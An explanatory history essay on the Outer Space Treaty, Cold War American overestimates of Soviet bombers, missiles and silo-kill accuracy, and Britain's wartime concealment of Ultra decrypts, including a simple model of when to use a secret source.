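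The Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June, and it opened for signature in January 1967. It prohibits weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, and forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. All states may explore and use space, but none may claim territory there. Governments are responsible for what their companies do in space.

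Bombs in orbit were easy to give up because they were inferior to missiles. NSC 5520 had pointed out that a bomb released from a satellite would not fall but would continue alongside it. To hit a target, the bomb needs a rocket to slow it down at the right moment. That moment seldom comes, because the Earth turns 22.5 degrees, or some 2,500 km at the equator, in the roughly 90 minutes a satellite in low orbit takes to circle it. If a bomb comes within reach of a particular city twice a day, it is less than half an hour from that city for only one hour in 24, so an attacker would need at least 24 bombs, evenly timed, to keep one always that close. One ICBM in a silo is always that close, and its crew can repair it. The 24 bombs could also threaten other cities at other times, but not all of them at once.

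The ban was also fairly safe to accept without inspectors. Radar could detect launches and track orbits, but it could not reveal what a satellite carried. A government might have hidden a bomb on one, but one or two bombs would have added little to arsenals of thousands. A real military advantage would have required dozens, and the other side would probably have noticed the tests and the pattern of launches. The Baruch Plan could not tolerate even a little undetected cheating, because in 1946 a few secret bombs would have mattered enormously.

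Rough parity helped less with the orbital ban than with the rest of the treaty. Both sides agreed to the ban in 1963 even though the United States was still far ahead in ICBMs. By 1966 neither could be sure of winning the race to the Moon, so a rule against claiming territory protected whichever side lost. That rule would have been harder to agree on after one of them had landed.

### What the treaty left open

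The treaty's limits were narrow, and governments have used most of the gaps:

| Activity | Under the treaty | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a nuclear missile through space | allowed | all ICBMs do this |
| Flying a warhead along part of an orbit | not clearly banned | the Soviet Union deployed such a weapon from 1969 to 1983 |
| Putting conventional weapons in orbit | allowed | the Soviets reportedly fired a cannon from a space station in 1975 |
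| Attacking satellites from the ground | not specifically banned | the United States, China, India and Russia have destroyed their own satellites in tests |
| Photographing other countries | not mentioned | now routine, including by private companies |
| Mining the Moon or asteroids | disputed | American law since 2015 lets companies own what they extract |

The partial-orbit weapon is the most revealing case, because the Soviets kept it while giving up full-orbit weapons, which had little military value, under the Outer Space Treaty. A warhead on a partial orbit could approach the United States from the south, where the country had few warning radars. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, disclosed the programme in November 1967, weeks after the treaty took effect. He argued that it broke no rule, since the warhead would come down before completing an orbit and the tests had carried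 no nuclear weapon.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit still stands, and no country is publicly known to have broken it. Any party may leave the treaty on a year's notice, but none has done so. The most serious doubt concerns Russia, which American officials said in 2024 was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this, but in April of that year it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Such a weapon weakens one of the original reasons for agreement. A single bomb in orbit is of little use against a city, but it could disable many satellites, and armies and economies now depend on thousands of them.

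The United States is using a different gap in the Outer Space Treaty, which allows interceptors in orbit as long as they carry no weapon of mass destruction. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, that is to include such interceptors.

Freedom of overflight has held up best, and no major power now claims that a satellite needs permission to pass overhead. The safety of satellites is less certain. A Russian diplomat warned in 2022 that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. From 1972, American and Soviet arms treaties included a promise not to interfere with the satellites used to verify compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, contained the same promise but expired on 5 February 2026.

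## Misjudged windows from the bomber gap to the window of vulnerability

The satellites that Soviet leaders learned to tolerate had already corrected a serious American mistake by showing how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961. Between 1955 and 1983 many Americans feared that the Soviets were about to gain a dangerous lead, first in bombers, then in missiles, and finally in the ability to destroy American missiles in their silos. The forecasts were far too high each time. Governments act on the leads they believe in, so these errors cost money and raised tensions much as a real Soviet lead would have.

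### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviets flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand repeatedly, in different formations. The Bison looked comparable to the American B-52. Western observers thought they had seen at least twenty, added the usual allowance for aircraft under repair or elsewhere, and concluded that there might be forty. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. That July the Soviets also showed three Bear turboprop heavy bombers.

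In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast by the American intelligence agencies, predicted 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by then. The forecast was based on what Soviet factories could produce and what the analysts thought Soviet leaders needed. The analysts admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They also warned that Moscow might decide to concentrate on missiles, which it did. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, together less than a third of the number forecast.

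The first U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, in July 1956, exposed the error. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons, but CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the photographs showed none at any of nine long-range bomber bases. The White House used this evidence to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. But the photographs covered only some of the bases, since the March estimate had counted about 25, and the agencies kept overstating Soviet production until the end of 1957.

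Secrecy also kept the dispute alive. When the CIA issued lower figures in November 1956, it could not reveal their source. Some members of Congress suspected that someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to save money. Many CIA analysts were not allowed to see the photographs. By then, Congress had voted the Air Force roughly $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested.

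### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM in August 1957, six weeks before Sputnik. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief that it was building them in large numbers. In November 1959 he claimed that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. Earlier that year the American defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had told senators that the Soviets might have three times as many operational ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. He expected the gap to close once the United States had its more advanced solid-fuelled missiles, but the ratio made the headlines.

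John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an intelligence official's recollection, describes press reports that year that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none. The intelligence agencies could follow Soviet missile tests but had not found the bases. CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) recounts that two estimates in late 1959 began to forecast launchers as well as missiles, because launchers mattered more militarily. Another estimate, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, outlined three possible Soviet programmes. Under the fastest, they could have counted on severely damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo by about mid-1961.

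The forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers fell quickly as the evidence improved:

| Estimate | Date | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Air Force intelligence | November 1959 | 185 | 640 |
| National estimate | June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| National estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent from that estimate | September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The 1959 figures come from the military history website Weapons and Warfare, which calls the Air Force general who gave them "the worst offender". The June figures come from a memorandum published by the State Department, which shows that on 6 September the agencies' estimates still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125.

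Later that month, the State Department's estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) explained why the Soviets had so few ICBMs. Their first model was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and press on with a smaller successor. Photographs, including those from CORONA satellites, had let analysts match suspected bases to the test range. The analysts believed they had good coverage of just over half the likely areas, so their upper figure of 25 launchers allowed for any they had missed. Later accounts suggest the Soviets had no more than six: four at Plesetsk in northern Russia and two at the test range.

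The forecast for 1963 was also much more accurate. In another estimate published by the State Department, the agencies later put the number of operational launchers on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120. This was within the range they had given two years earlier and less than half the Air Force figure.

The September estimate confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. American allies therefore had good reason to worry about Soviet missiles, even though the United States was ahead in ICBMs.

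### From the bluff to Cuba

Khrushchev tried to use a lead he did not have to gain influence, especially over Berlin. His boasts could help him only while the Americans couldn't check them, and they gave Washington a reason to build up its own forces. After Sputnik, the United States offered medium-range missiles to its allies, and some of these later went to Turkey. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs.

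By then his officials had largely stopped believing in the gap. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that they had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. The build-up continued, and by the autumn of 1962 the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. The American missile programmes predated the alarm and would probably have produced a lead without it. But Khrushchev's bluff, which was meant to hide Soviet weakness, made those programmes easier to expand and so helped to create the imbalance.

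Kennedy's advisers then had to decide whether to expose the bluff. According to an account reposted by Weapons and Warfare, they feared that doing so would reveal how good American intelligence was and provoke a Soviet effort to catch up. Gilpatric exposed the bluff in a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961, saying that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. Gilpatric later said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that it addressed both the dispute over Berlin and discussions with the NATO allies.

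Seven months later Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, and some historians think the speech helped cause this decision. The Soviets had few missiles that could reach the United States from home and hundreds that could not, and the US government had just announced that it knew this. Medium-range missiles in Cuba could reach American cities. The Soviets planned to put about 40 launchers there, more than the entire ICBM force American intelligence had estimated they had the previous autumn.

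Others doubt the connection. Khrushchev recalled that his main aim was to protect Cuba, which CIA-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961, although he also mentioned the balance of power. The American missiles in Turkey and the deadlock over Berlin were further motives. Gilpatric said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he saw the missiles as an important tactical step that would complicate matters in Berlin and NATO, rather than as a major strategic move. He may have been reluctant to think his own speech had contributed to the crisis.

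The imbalance was probably a more important cause than the speech. Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, and the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop had published the lower American figures in September. But the speech made it harder for him to keep hiding the weakness with boasts. His choice of weapons fits well with wanting to fix that weakness quickly, but also with wanting to defend Cuba using missiles he already had in quantity.

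### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In the mid-1960s, American estimates mostly erred in the other direction, understating how many missiles the Soviets would build. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers. When it began putting MIRVs on these missiles in the mid-1970s, critics had recent reason to think the CIA was too complacent.

In 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, commissioned outside experts to write alternative assessments from the government's secret data. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet objectives, whose members became known as Team B. The panel's report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It also criticised them for assessing each Soviet weapons programme in isolation.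 The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still describes these as common faults in American assessments.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* gave a more mixed verdict. It accepted the idea of outside review and some of the technical criticisms. But it found that the organisers had chosen a panel on Soviet objectives that represented only one segment of opinion, and that the panel spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce new ones. Someone also leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

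The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and academics founded that year, argued the case publicly. Paul Nitze, who had opposed postponing the hydrogen bomb test in 1952, was a leading member. The argument began with a calculation that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90% of America's ICBMs with as few as 210 of their 1,400. Each of the 210 would carry ten warheads, enough to aim two at every American silo.

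The group expected most American bombers and submarines to survive such an attack, but submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. A president could therefore retaliate mainly against cities, and he might prefer to give in because the Soviets would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. If both governments could foresee this, the threat of an attack would be enough to make Washington yield in a crisis. New American missiles would not arrive until the mid to late 1980s, so the "window of vulnerability" would last for several years. Henry Kissinger spoke of five to seven perilous years.

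The argument depended on what Soviet leaders would risk. They would have had to fire some 2,000 warheads in a closely timed attack that nobody had rehearsed in full. The fallout would probably have killed millions of Americans, and Soviet leaders would then have had to trust the president not to retaliate from submarines. Nitze and his allies answered that Soviet leaders believed a country could win a nuclear war. Critics could not disprove this at the time, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* objected that the window was an exclusively Western idea that no Soviet authority had endorsed.

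### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, where to put the MX, a new ten-warhead ICBM. Officials had considered moving the missiles among many shelters or packing them close together, and Congress had just rejected the latest plan. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) reported in April that the vulnerability of the silos was a smaller problem when considered alongside the bombers and submarines.

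Submarines at sea could survive an attack on land bases and retaliate. The bombers and the silos also protected each other, because Soviet submarine missiles could hit the bomber bases within minutes of launch, while Soviet ICBMs needed about half an hour to reach the silos. If the Soviets launched everything together, the bomber bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, giving a president time to launch the American ICBMs. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that all the warheads landed together, the bombers on alert would have time to take off. The commission still thought the ICBM problem serious enough to recommend a small single-warhead missile for later, which would be a less attractive target.

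The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 19 April Reagan endorsed the commission's recommendation to put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming. An article published by the Belfer Center describes the commission as primarily an attempt at political compromise, after earlier panels had failed to find a technical solution. Congress eventually paid for only 50 missiles in silos. The alarm about vulnerable silos had also increased support for the more accurate Trident II submarine missile and for Reagan's missile defence programme, and had helped turn senators against SALT II.

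### What the Soviet records showed

Twenty-five years later, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) checked the fears against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. The crucial number was missile accuracy, which engineers usually measure as the radius around the target within which half of a missile's warheads land.

In 1974 American agencies put this distance at about 470 metres for the first Soviet MIRVed missiles. After Team B argued that the missiles were more accurate, the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres. This made the estimate worse, because the Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres. In October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions. American analysts apparently mistook these for the more advanced missiles they expected in the 1980s, and estimated the distance at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners assumed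 350 to 400 metres, and even that may have been optimistic, since the tests covered a shorter distance than a real attack would. Missiles accurate to 220 metres entered service only in 1988.

A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. If half of all warheads land within a distance d of the target, the chance that one lands within a radius r is

1 − 0.5^((r/d)²)

Suppose a half-megaton warhead destroys a Minuteman silo within 340 metres, and 85% of missiles work, as Podvig assumes. With two warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos, and independent failures, the results are:

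| Half of warheads land within | Chance for one warhead | Chance for two | Silos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 0.69 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 280 m | 0.54 | 0.79 | 210 |
| 350 m | 0.41 | 0.65 | 350 |
| 400 m | 0.33 | 0.56 | 440 |
| 700 m | 0.13 | 0.24 | 760 |

The American accuracy figures give results close to a 1981 estimate that an attack would destroy 75 to 80% of the silos at that time and about 90% by the mid-1980s. With the Soviet figures, three or four times as many silos survive as in the 90% case. Still, Podvig's conclusion that the Soviets could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force seems too strong. The improved missiles destroy slightly more than half the silos in this calculation, and by his own estimate the Soviet force in 1991 barely reached the level that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

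The forecasts also exaggerated the size of the force. In 1981 and 1982 American intelligence predicted about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988. Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500, and counting every warhead on the missiles Podvig lists for 1988 gives about 6,500.

The evidence on Soviet intentions is less conclusive, but it supports the same view. The Soviets invested heavily in mobile missiles, electronics that could withstand radiation, and ways to give orders during an attack. In 1980 they shelved a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate. These choices make more sense for retaliation than for a first strike, though ten accurate warheads on a heavy missile could have served either purpose. In interviews summarised in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*,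 former officials described a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Officers had obvious reasons to say this after the Cold War, so the weapons records are better evidence.

### How the estimates went wrong

In all three cases, analysts treated what the Soviets could build as a guide to what they would build. The 1956 bomber estimate was meant to describe "gross capabilities", meaning the probable maximum attack, which readers could easily mistake for a prediction. In the 1970s, when the Soviets were adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, one high projection put the total at 14,000 by the mid-1980s. But the Soviets could stop production or switch to something else, as they did with the Bison bomber and their first ICBM.

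Analysts also filled gaps in the evidence by assuming hostile intentions. This was not always a mistake, since the September 1961 estimate assumed that Soviet leaders still wanted several hundred ICBMs, and by the end of the decade they had many more. But military preparations are weak evidence of a wish for war. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defence of the exercise written ten years later, cites an American official who thought that failing to plan for victory would be grounds for his removal from office. Similar Soviet preparations were no more proof of an intention to attack than the American ones were.

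Institutional interest also influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which would receive much of the money, gave the highest figures for both Soviet bombers and Soviet missiles. Calls for more American bombers predated the evidence. Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that in January 1948 a presidential commission asked for 120 more than Truman thought advisable. But the CIA also overestimated both, though it would not have operated the American bombers or missiles built in response. Interest explains the differences between agencies better than it explains their shared error, which came mainly from poor information.

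Belief in the window of vulnerability also depended on overlooking what Soviet planners had to fear. American analysts thought Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, and by some estimates as much as 25,000. The strongest silos were built to withstand 1,500, and in 1979 about two-fifths could withstand no more than 150. Podvig calculates that the Soviets could expect only about 300 of their nearly 1,400 ICBMs to survive an American first strike that year, and fewer later as American missiles improved. Soviet planners thus faced their own window of vulnerability when Americans thought Moscow was most likely to take risks.

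### Is overestimating the cheaper mistake?

A member of Congress complained at a 1976 hearing that the United States had spent a lot of money closing gaps that did not exist or did not matter. The usual reply is that it is better to waste money by overestimating a rival than to risk losing a war by underestimating it. If being caught without an extra weapons programme would do 20 times as much harm as paying for it, the programme is worth buying when the chance of needing it is above 5%. Most such purchases will therefore look wasteful afterwards, even when the decision was right. American forecasters had also underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting its first atomic bomb later than it came.

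This argument for insurance is sound only if the rival does not react. The American missile buildup after 1957 gave Moscow a reason to match it, and may have contributed to the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba. A false alarm can also give a government a motive for preventive war, though Eisenhower and his successors did not start one.

The argument also doesn't justify replacing the most likely number with the worst one, because a government can report an honest range and still prepare for the high end. Some purchases make sense across the whole range, as missile submarines did in 1961 whether the Soviets had six launchers or 600. The case for putting the MX in Minuteman silos was weaker. If the silos were vulnerable, the new missiles would be too, and if they weren't, there was no window of vulnerability for the MX to close.

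## Using the Ultra secret without revealing it

Kennedy's advisers were reluctant to expose Khrushchev's missile bluff in 1961, partly because this would reveal how good American intelligence was. Britain had faced the same problem on a larger scale in the Second World War, when it was reading secret German radio messages. The case is older than the others here, but it is the best-documented example of a lead that ends when the other side learns of it. Britain's advantage lasted only as long as German officers trusted their ciphers, which they could have made secure again with some effort.

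### Enigma and Ultra

Enigma was an electromechanical cipher machine. Pressing a letter lit up a substitute letter and turned a set of rotors, so the substitution changed with every letter. Sender and receiver had to start from the same settings, called the key, and most keys changed at midnight. The German army, navy, air force, railways and secret service had their own keys, about fifty at one time. Someone who captured a machine still had to find each day's key for each network.

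Polish mathematicians first broke the military Enigma in 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and his colleagues built the Bombe, a much more powerful version of a Polish machine, to search for the daily keys. They also relied on captured documents and on mistakes by German operators. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra, a name that also covered decrypts of an Italian machine cipher and of the teleprinter ciphers used between Berlin and its senior commanders.

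Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In a public lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) dates Ultra's first real contribution to the spring of 1941. Bletchley had been reading German air force messages for a year by then, but the armed forces had made little practical use of them. In a seminar with the same title, Hinsley (1993) explains that, at its best, Bletchley solved the most important keys by breakfast and could then read the rest of the day's messages on those networks as they arrived. Its output of German decrypts rose from 30,000 a month to 90,000.

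### When to spend a secret

A commander who acts on a decrypt may gain something now, but the enemy may work out how he knew. The political scientist Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated cracked codes, double agents and new weapons as versions of this problem. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, later applied the same reasoning to secret flaws in computer systems. Let G be the gain from using the secret now and V the value of still having it in the next period. Let P be the chance that it survives if its holder does nothing, S the chance that it survives being used, and w the weight given to the next period relative to this one. Using the secret is worth G + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the holder should use it when

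G > w(P − S)V

In words, the immediate gain has to exceed the added chance of discovery multiplied by the value of all future reading.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decrypt reveals the route of a convoy and sinking it is worth 10. Future reading is worth 200, mainly because it may help with a later invasion, and w is 1. If the navy leaves the convoy alone, the chance of still reading the cipher next month is 95%. If ships sink it with no visible explanation for how they found it, the chance falls to 80%. The attack loses 0.15 × 200 = 30 in expected future intelligence, more than the 10 gained, so the navy should let the convoy pass. If an aircraft flies over the convoy first, so that the enemy blames the aircraft, the chance falls only to 92%. The loss is then 0.03 × 200 = 6, and the attack is worthwhile. Near the end of the war, when future reading might be worth only 50, even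 the attack without an aircraft would lose only 7.5.

A series of attacks can end a navy's ability to read the enemy's cipher, even if each attack is sensible. A navy that makes one covered attack a month has about a 37% chance of still reading the cipher after a year, compared with 54% if it never attacks.

Axelrod and Iliev also show how selective the holder should be. In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain this year, and using the secret halves its chance of surviving. If an unused secret has only a 10% chance of lasting the year, the holder should use it at once, however low the stakes. If an unused secret is certain to last, the holder should wait for a 4 or more. If it is certain to last and the possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder should wait for 16 or 32. In war a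 few events matter far more than the rest, which is a reason for patience.

The formula treats each use separately, but an enemy who dismisses one coincidence may become suspicious after ten. It also treats discovery as all or nothing, but Bletchley could lose one key and keep the others, although all of them would have been in danger if the Germans had concluded that Enigma itself was insecure.

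### Hiding the source

The British limited the number of people who knew about Ultra. Special liaison units, attached to the main headquarters in the field, received Ultra from Britain in separate ciphers. A liaison officer usually handed the commander a summary, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Many officers who acted on the information did not know where it came from. In the early years, reports often credited it to "Boniface", an invented British spy with a network of agents in Germany.

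In the Mediterranean, Ultra revealed the sailings of supply ships for Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa, but commanders had to arrange a sighting before they attacked. They sent an aircraft or submarine to where it would meet the ship, without telling the crew why. The crew then reported the sighting by radio, so the enemy could intercept the report. Commanders also sent searches elsewhere so that their own crews would not notice that the first search always succeeded. According to Hinsley's seminar, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft. These numbers may be rough, since Hinsley's seminar gives a peak of 2,000 Italian machine decrypts a day, while his lecture gives 4,000 for the busiest month.

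Commanders sometimes broke the rule when the stakes were high. By one account, five ships left Naples with supplies that Rommel urgently needed, and there was no time to stage a sighting. The British sank all five, then radioed congratulations to a fictitious spy in Naples, hoping the Germans would read the message. In July 1942, with Rommel inside Egypt, the authorities let staff in Cairo decrypt one valuable key locally to save time, a rare exception to the security rules.

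Britain was also cautious with the Soviet Union. From the summer of 1941 it sent Moscow regular summaries about German forces, attributing them to well-placed German officers whose reports came through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials in charge of Ultra resisted. Decrypts showed that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers, so they might discover Ultra through Soviet messages.

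### Rommel's supply ships

In late 1941 the share of Rommel's supply ships that the British sank rose from 20% to 50%, which helped them push him back across Libya. Cover stories kept Germany from learning that codebreaking was behind the losses, but they couldn't stop it from responding. Germany sent more aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean and bombed Malta until the British could no longer attack from there, so the shipping decrypts were of little use for several months.

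Once Britain had resupplied Malta, the decrypts became useful again. In the second half of August 1942 the British destroyed 33% of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41% of the fuel. In October they sank 45% of the cargo. Hinsley thinks Ultra alone kept Rommel out of Cairo that summer, and quotes the British commander, Claude Auchinleck, saying much the same. He gives it less credit for the victory at El Alamein in October and November, when the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as Rommel.

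Knowing the enemy's plans was not always enough to win. In May 1941 Ultra gave the defenders of Crete full details of the coming German airborne attack. They inflicted heavy losses but still lost the island. Some people at Bletchley thought the commanders had misused the intelligence, but Hinsley later suspected that this criticism was wrong.

### Routing convoys around the U-boats

In the Atlantic, the navy used Ultra mainly to avoid combat. Bletchley began to read naval Enigma with little delay in June 1941, and the Admiralty steered convoys around the U-boat patrols. U-boats had sunk an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June. In the second half of the year they averaged 120,000. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, over those six months. This implies that U-boats would otherwise have sunk about 370,000 tons a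 month, which is plausible because there were more of them but cannot be verified.

The British did not need a cover story when a single ship avoided the U-boats, but over time the pattern was suspicious, because Germany had more and more U-boats at sea and they were finding fewer convoys. The British spread rumours of a radar that could detect submarines from hundreds of miles away, even under water, and told their pilots to describe it if the Germans captured and questioned them.

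On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. The navy had not concluded that anyone was reading the old machine's messages, so Britain lost this access through an ordinary improvement in security. P in the rule was therefore below 1, and Britain would have lost the access even if it had held off using it.

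The interruption is a partial test of what Ultra achieved. At first the effect is hard to see, because most of the U-boats had moved to the American coast. When they returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, shipping losses rose sharply. After Bletchley broke the new key, sinkings fell until the end of February 1943, even though the number of U-boats kept growing. By March there were too many for the convoys to steer around, and losses were again close to a level that would have disrupted British supplies. The Allies then attacked the U-boats near the convoys, using better radar, long-range aircraft and small carriers as well as Ultra, and in May Germany withdrew them from the North Atlantic. Ultra was therefore probably a major cause of the successes of 1941, but only one of several causes of the victory in 1943.

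### How the Germans explained away the signs

German commanders suspected a leak several times. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered a review after a British destroyer appeared at a small Caribbean island where three U-boats were meeting. The experts told him that Enigma was not the source of the leak. He had the settings changed anyway, which stopped Bletchley from reading the messages for a time. The Italians also warned the Germans that the Allies behaved as if they were reading German messages, but the Germans dismissed the warning.

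German cipher experts knew that an attack on Enigma was possible in theory, but thought it would take an impractical amount of work. They were nearly right, since few governments would have committed thousands of people and specially built machines to it. Radar gave the Germans another explanation for their U-boat losses, and Allied radar was in fact improving. Even after the war, a former U-boat officer who wrote a history for the Admiralty attributed the U-boats' defeat chiefly to radar.

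According to Hinsley, the Germans also read a cipher that the British and American navies used for convoys from 1940 to the end of 1942. They were reassured to find no sign in these messages that the Allies were reading Enigma, although their own success should have reminded them that a navy can go on using a broken cipher for years. The messages gave no sign because the British sent Ultra to ships in one-time pads, a cipher that uses each key only once and that the Germans could not read. British officers also trusted their convoy cipher for too long, even though they knew well what codebreakers could do.

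### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

On the night of 14 November 1940, about 300 German bombers attacked Coventry and killed 507 civilians. According to a popular story, Churchill knew the target from Ultra and left the city undefended to protect the secret. McIver (2002), in *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence*, traces the story to three books, the first by F. W. Winterbotham, who had run the distribution of Ultra. In 1979 Axelrod mentioned the claim in a footnote and noted that two historians disputed it.

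The documents of the time contradict the story. A government note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water" October-November 1940* shows that by 12 November officials expected a huge raid around the full moon, code-named Moonlight Sonata, but had three possible target areas. The historian Martin Gilbert explains that the decrypts gave no target. The intelligence report Churchill received listed places in and around London and on the Kent and Essex coasts (Gilbert 2008). On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the latest message. He turned back because he expected an attack on London, and spent much of the evening on the roof of the Air Ministry waiting for it. In an account published by the International Churchill Society, one of his private secretaries says that no dilemma arose, because nobody knew the target until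 the Germans switched on their guiding radio beam.

The government's one warning about Coventry came from a captured German airman, who told his room-mate that the targets would be Coventry and Birmingham, some time between 15 and 20 November. Analysts doubted this because newer information pointed to London. They may have judged badly, but the warning counts against the story that Churchill sacrificed Coventry to protect Ultra, because he could have used the prisoner's remark to justify reinforcing the city without putting the secret at risk.

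The authorities did try to defend Coventry. At 3 a.m. on 14 November 1940 they issued orders for a counter-plan that included jamming the German navigation beams and bombing the airfields. They activated the plan when the beams revealed the target, and about a hundred British fighters flew that night. Coventry already had five times as many anti-aircraft guns per head as London. These defences failed, as night defences usually did that year.

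### Did Ultra shorten the war by two years?

Hinsley said in a seminar that without Ultra the war in Europe would have lasted at least two years longer, and probably four. He did not think Ultra won the war, because Britain and the Soviet Union had survived the worst of it with little help from codebreaking.

Hinsley argues that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Cairo in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to clear North Africa. Without Ultra against the U-boats, they could not have built up enough shipping and supplies to invade France in 1944. By 1945 Germany would have completed its coastal defences and had new types of submarine, jet aircraft and a full campaign of missile attacks on Britain. The landings only narrowly succeeded even with Ultra, which had helped the Allies correctly identify and locate all but two of the 58 German divisions in the west. Hinsley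 therefore concludes that without Ultra the invasion would have taken place in 1946 at the earliest.

When someone at the seminar asked about the atomic bomb, Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not really take it into account, though he thought the Allies might well have dropped it on Germany. The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson bases his estimate on the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the United States had a usable bomb by August, so he suggests that Ultra shortened the war by about three months, and would have shortened it by up to two years if the bomb had failed. The historian Guy Hartcup thinks nobody can calculate a figure.

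The Soviet army poses an equally serious problem for Hinsley's argument. It did most of the fighting against Germany and was advancing well before the Normandy landings, so a later invasion need not have meant a later German defeat. Hinsley admitted in his lecture that he could not say what would have happened in the east. His case that the invasion would have been long delayed is fairly strong, but he did not show that Germany's defeat would have been delayed by as much. He was sometimes more cautious. A British Academy memoir of him reports that he thought Ultra had shortened the war by perhaps two years and certainly by one.

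### Disclosure in 1974, and Venona

In May 1945 Churchill asked everyone who had received Ultra not to reveal it, and most of them kept the secret for almost thirty years. Polish and French writers published parts of the story first. In 1974 the British government let Winterbotham publish *The Ultra Secret*, which he wrote from memory, and from 1977 it released the decrypts themselves. Until then the standard histories described Allied decisions without mentioning the intelligence behind them.

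The secret still had value after the war because other governments went on using Enigma and similar machines, and some later bought commercial machines that Western agencies had secretly weakened. British officials also remembered that Moscow had changed its ciphers in the 1920s after ministers quoted decrypted Soviet messages in public.

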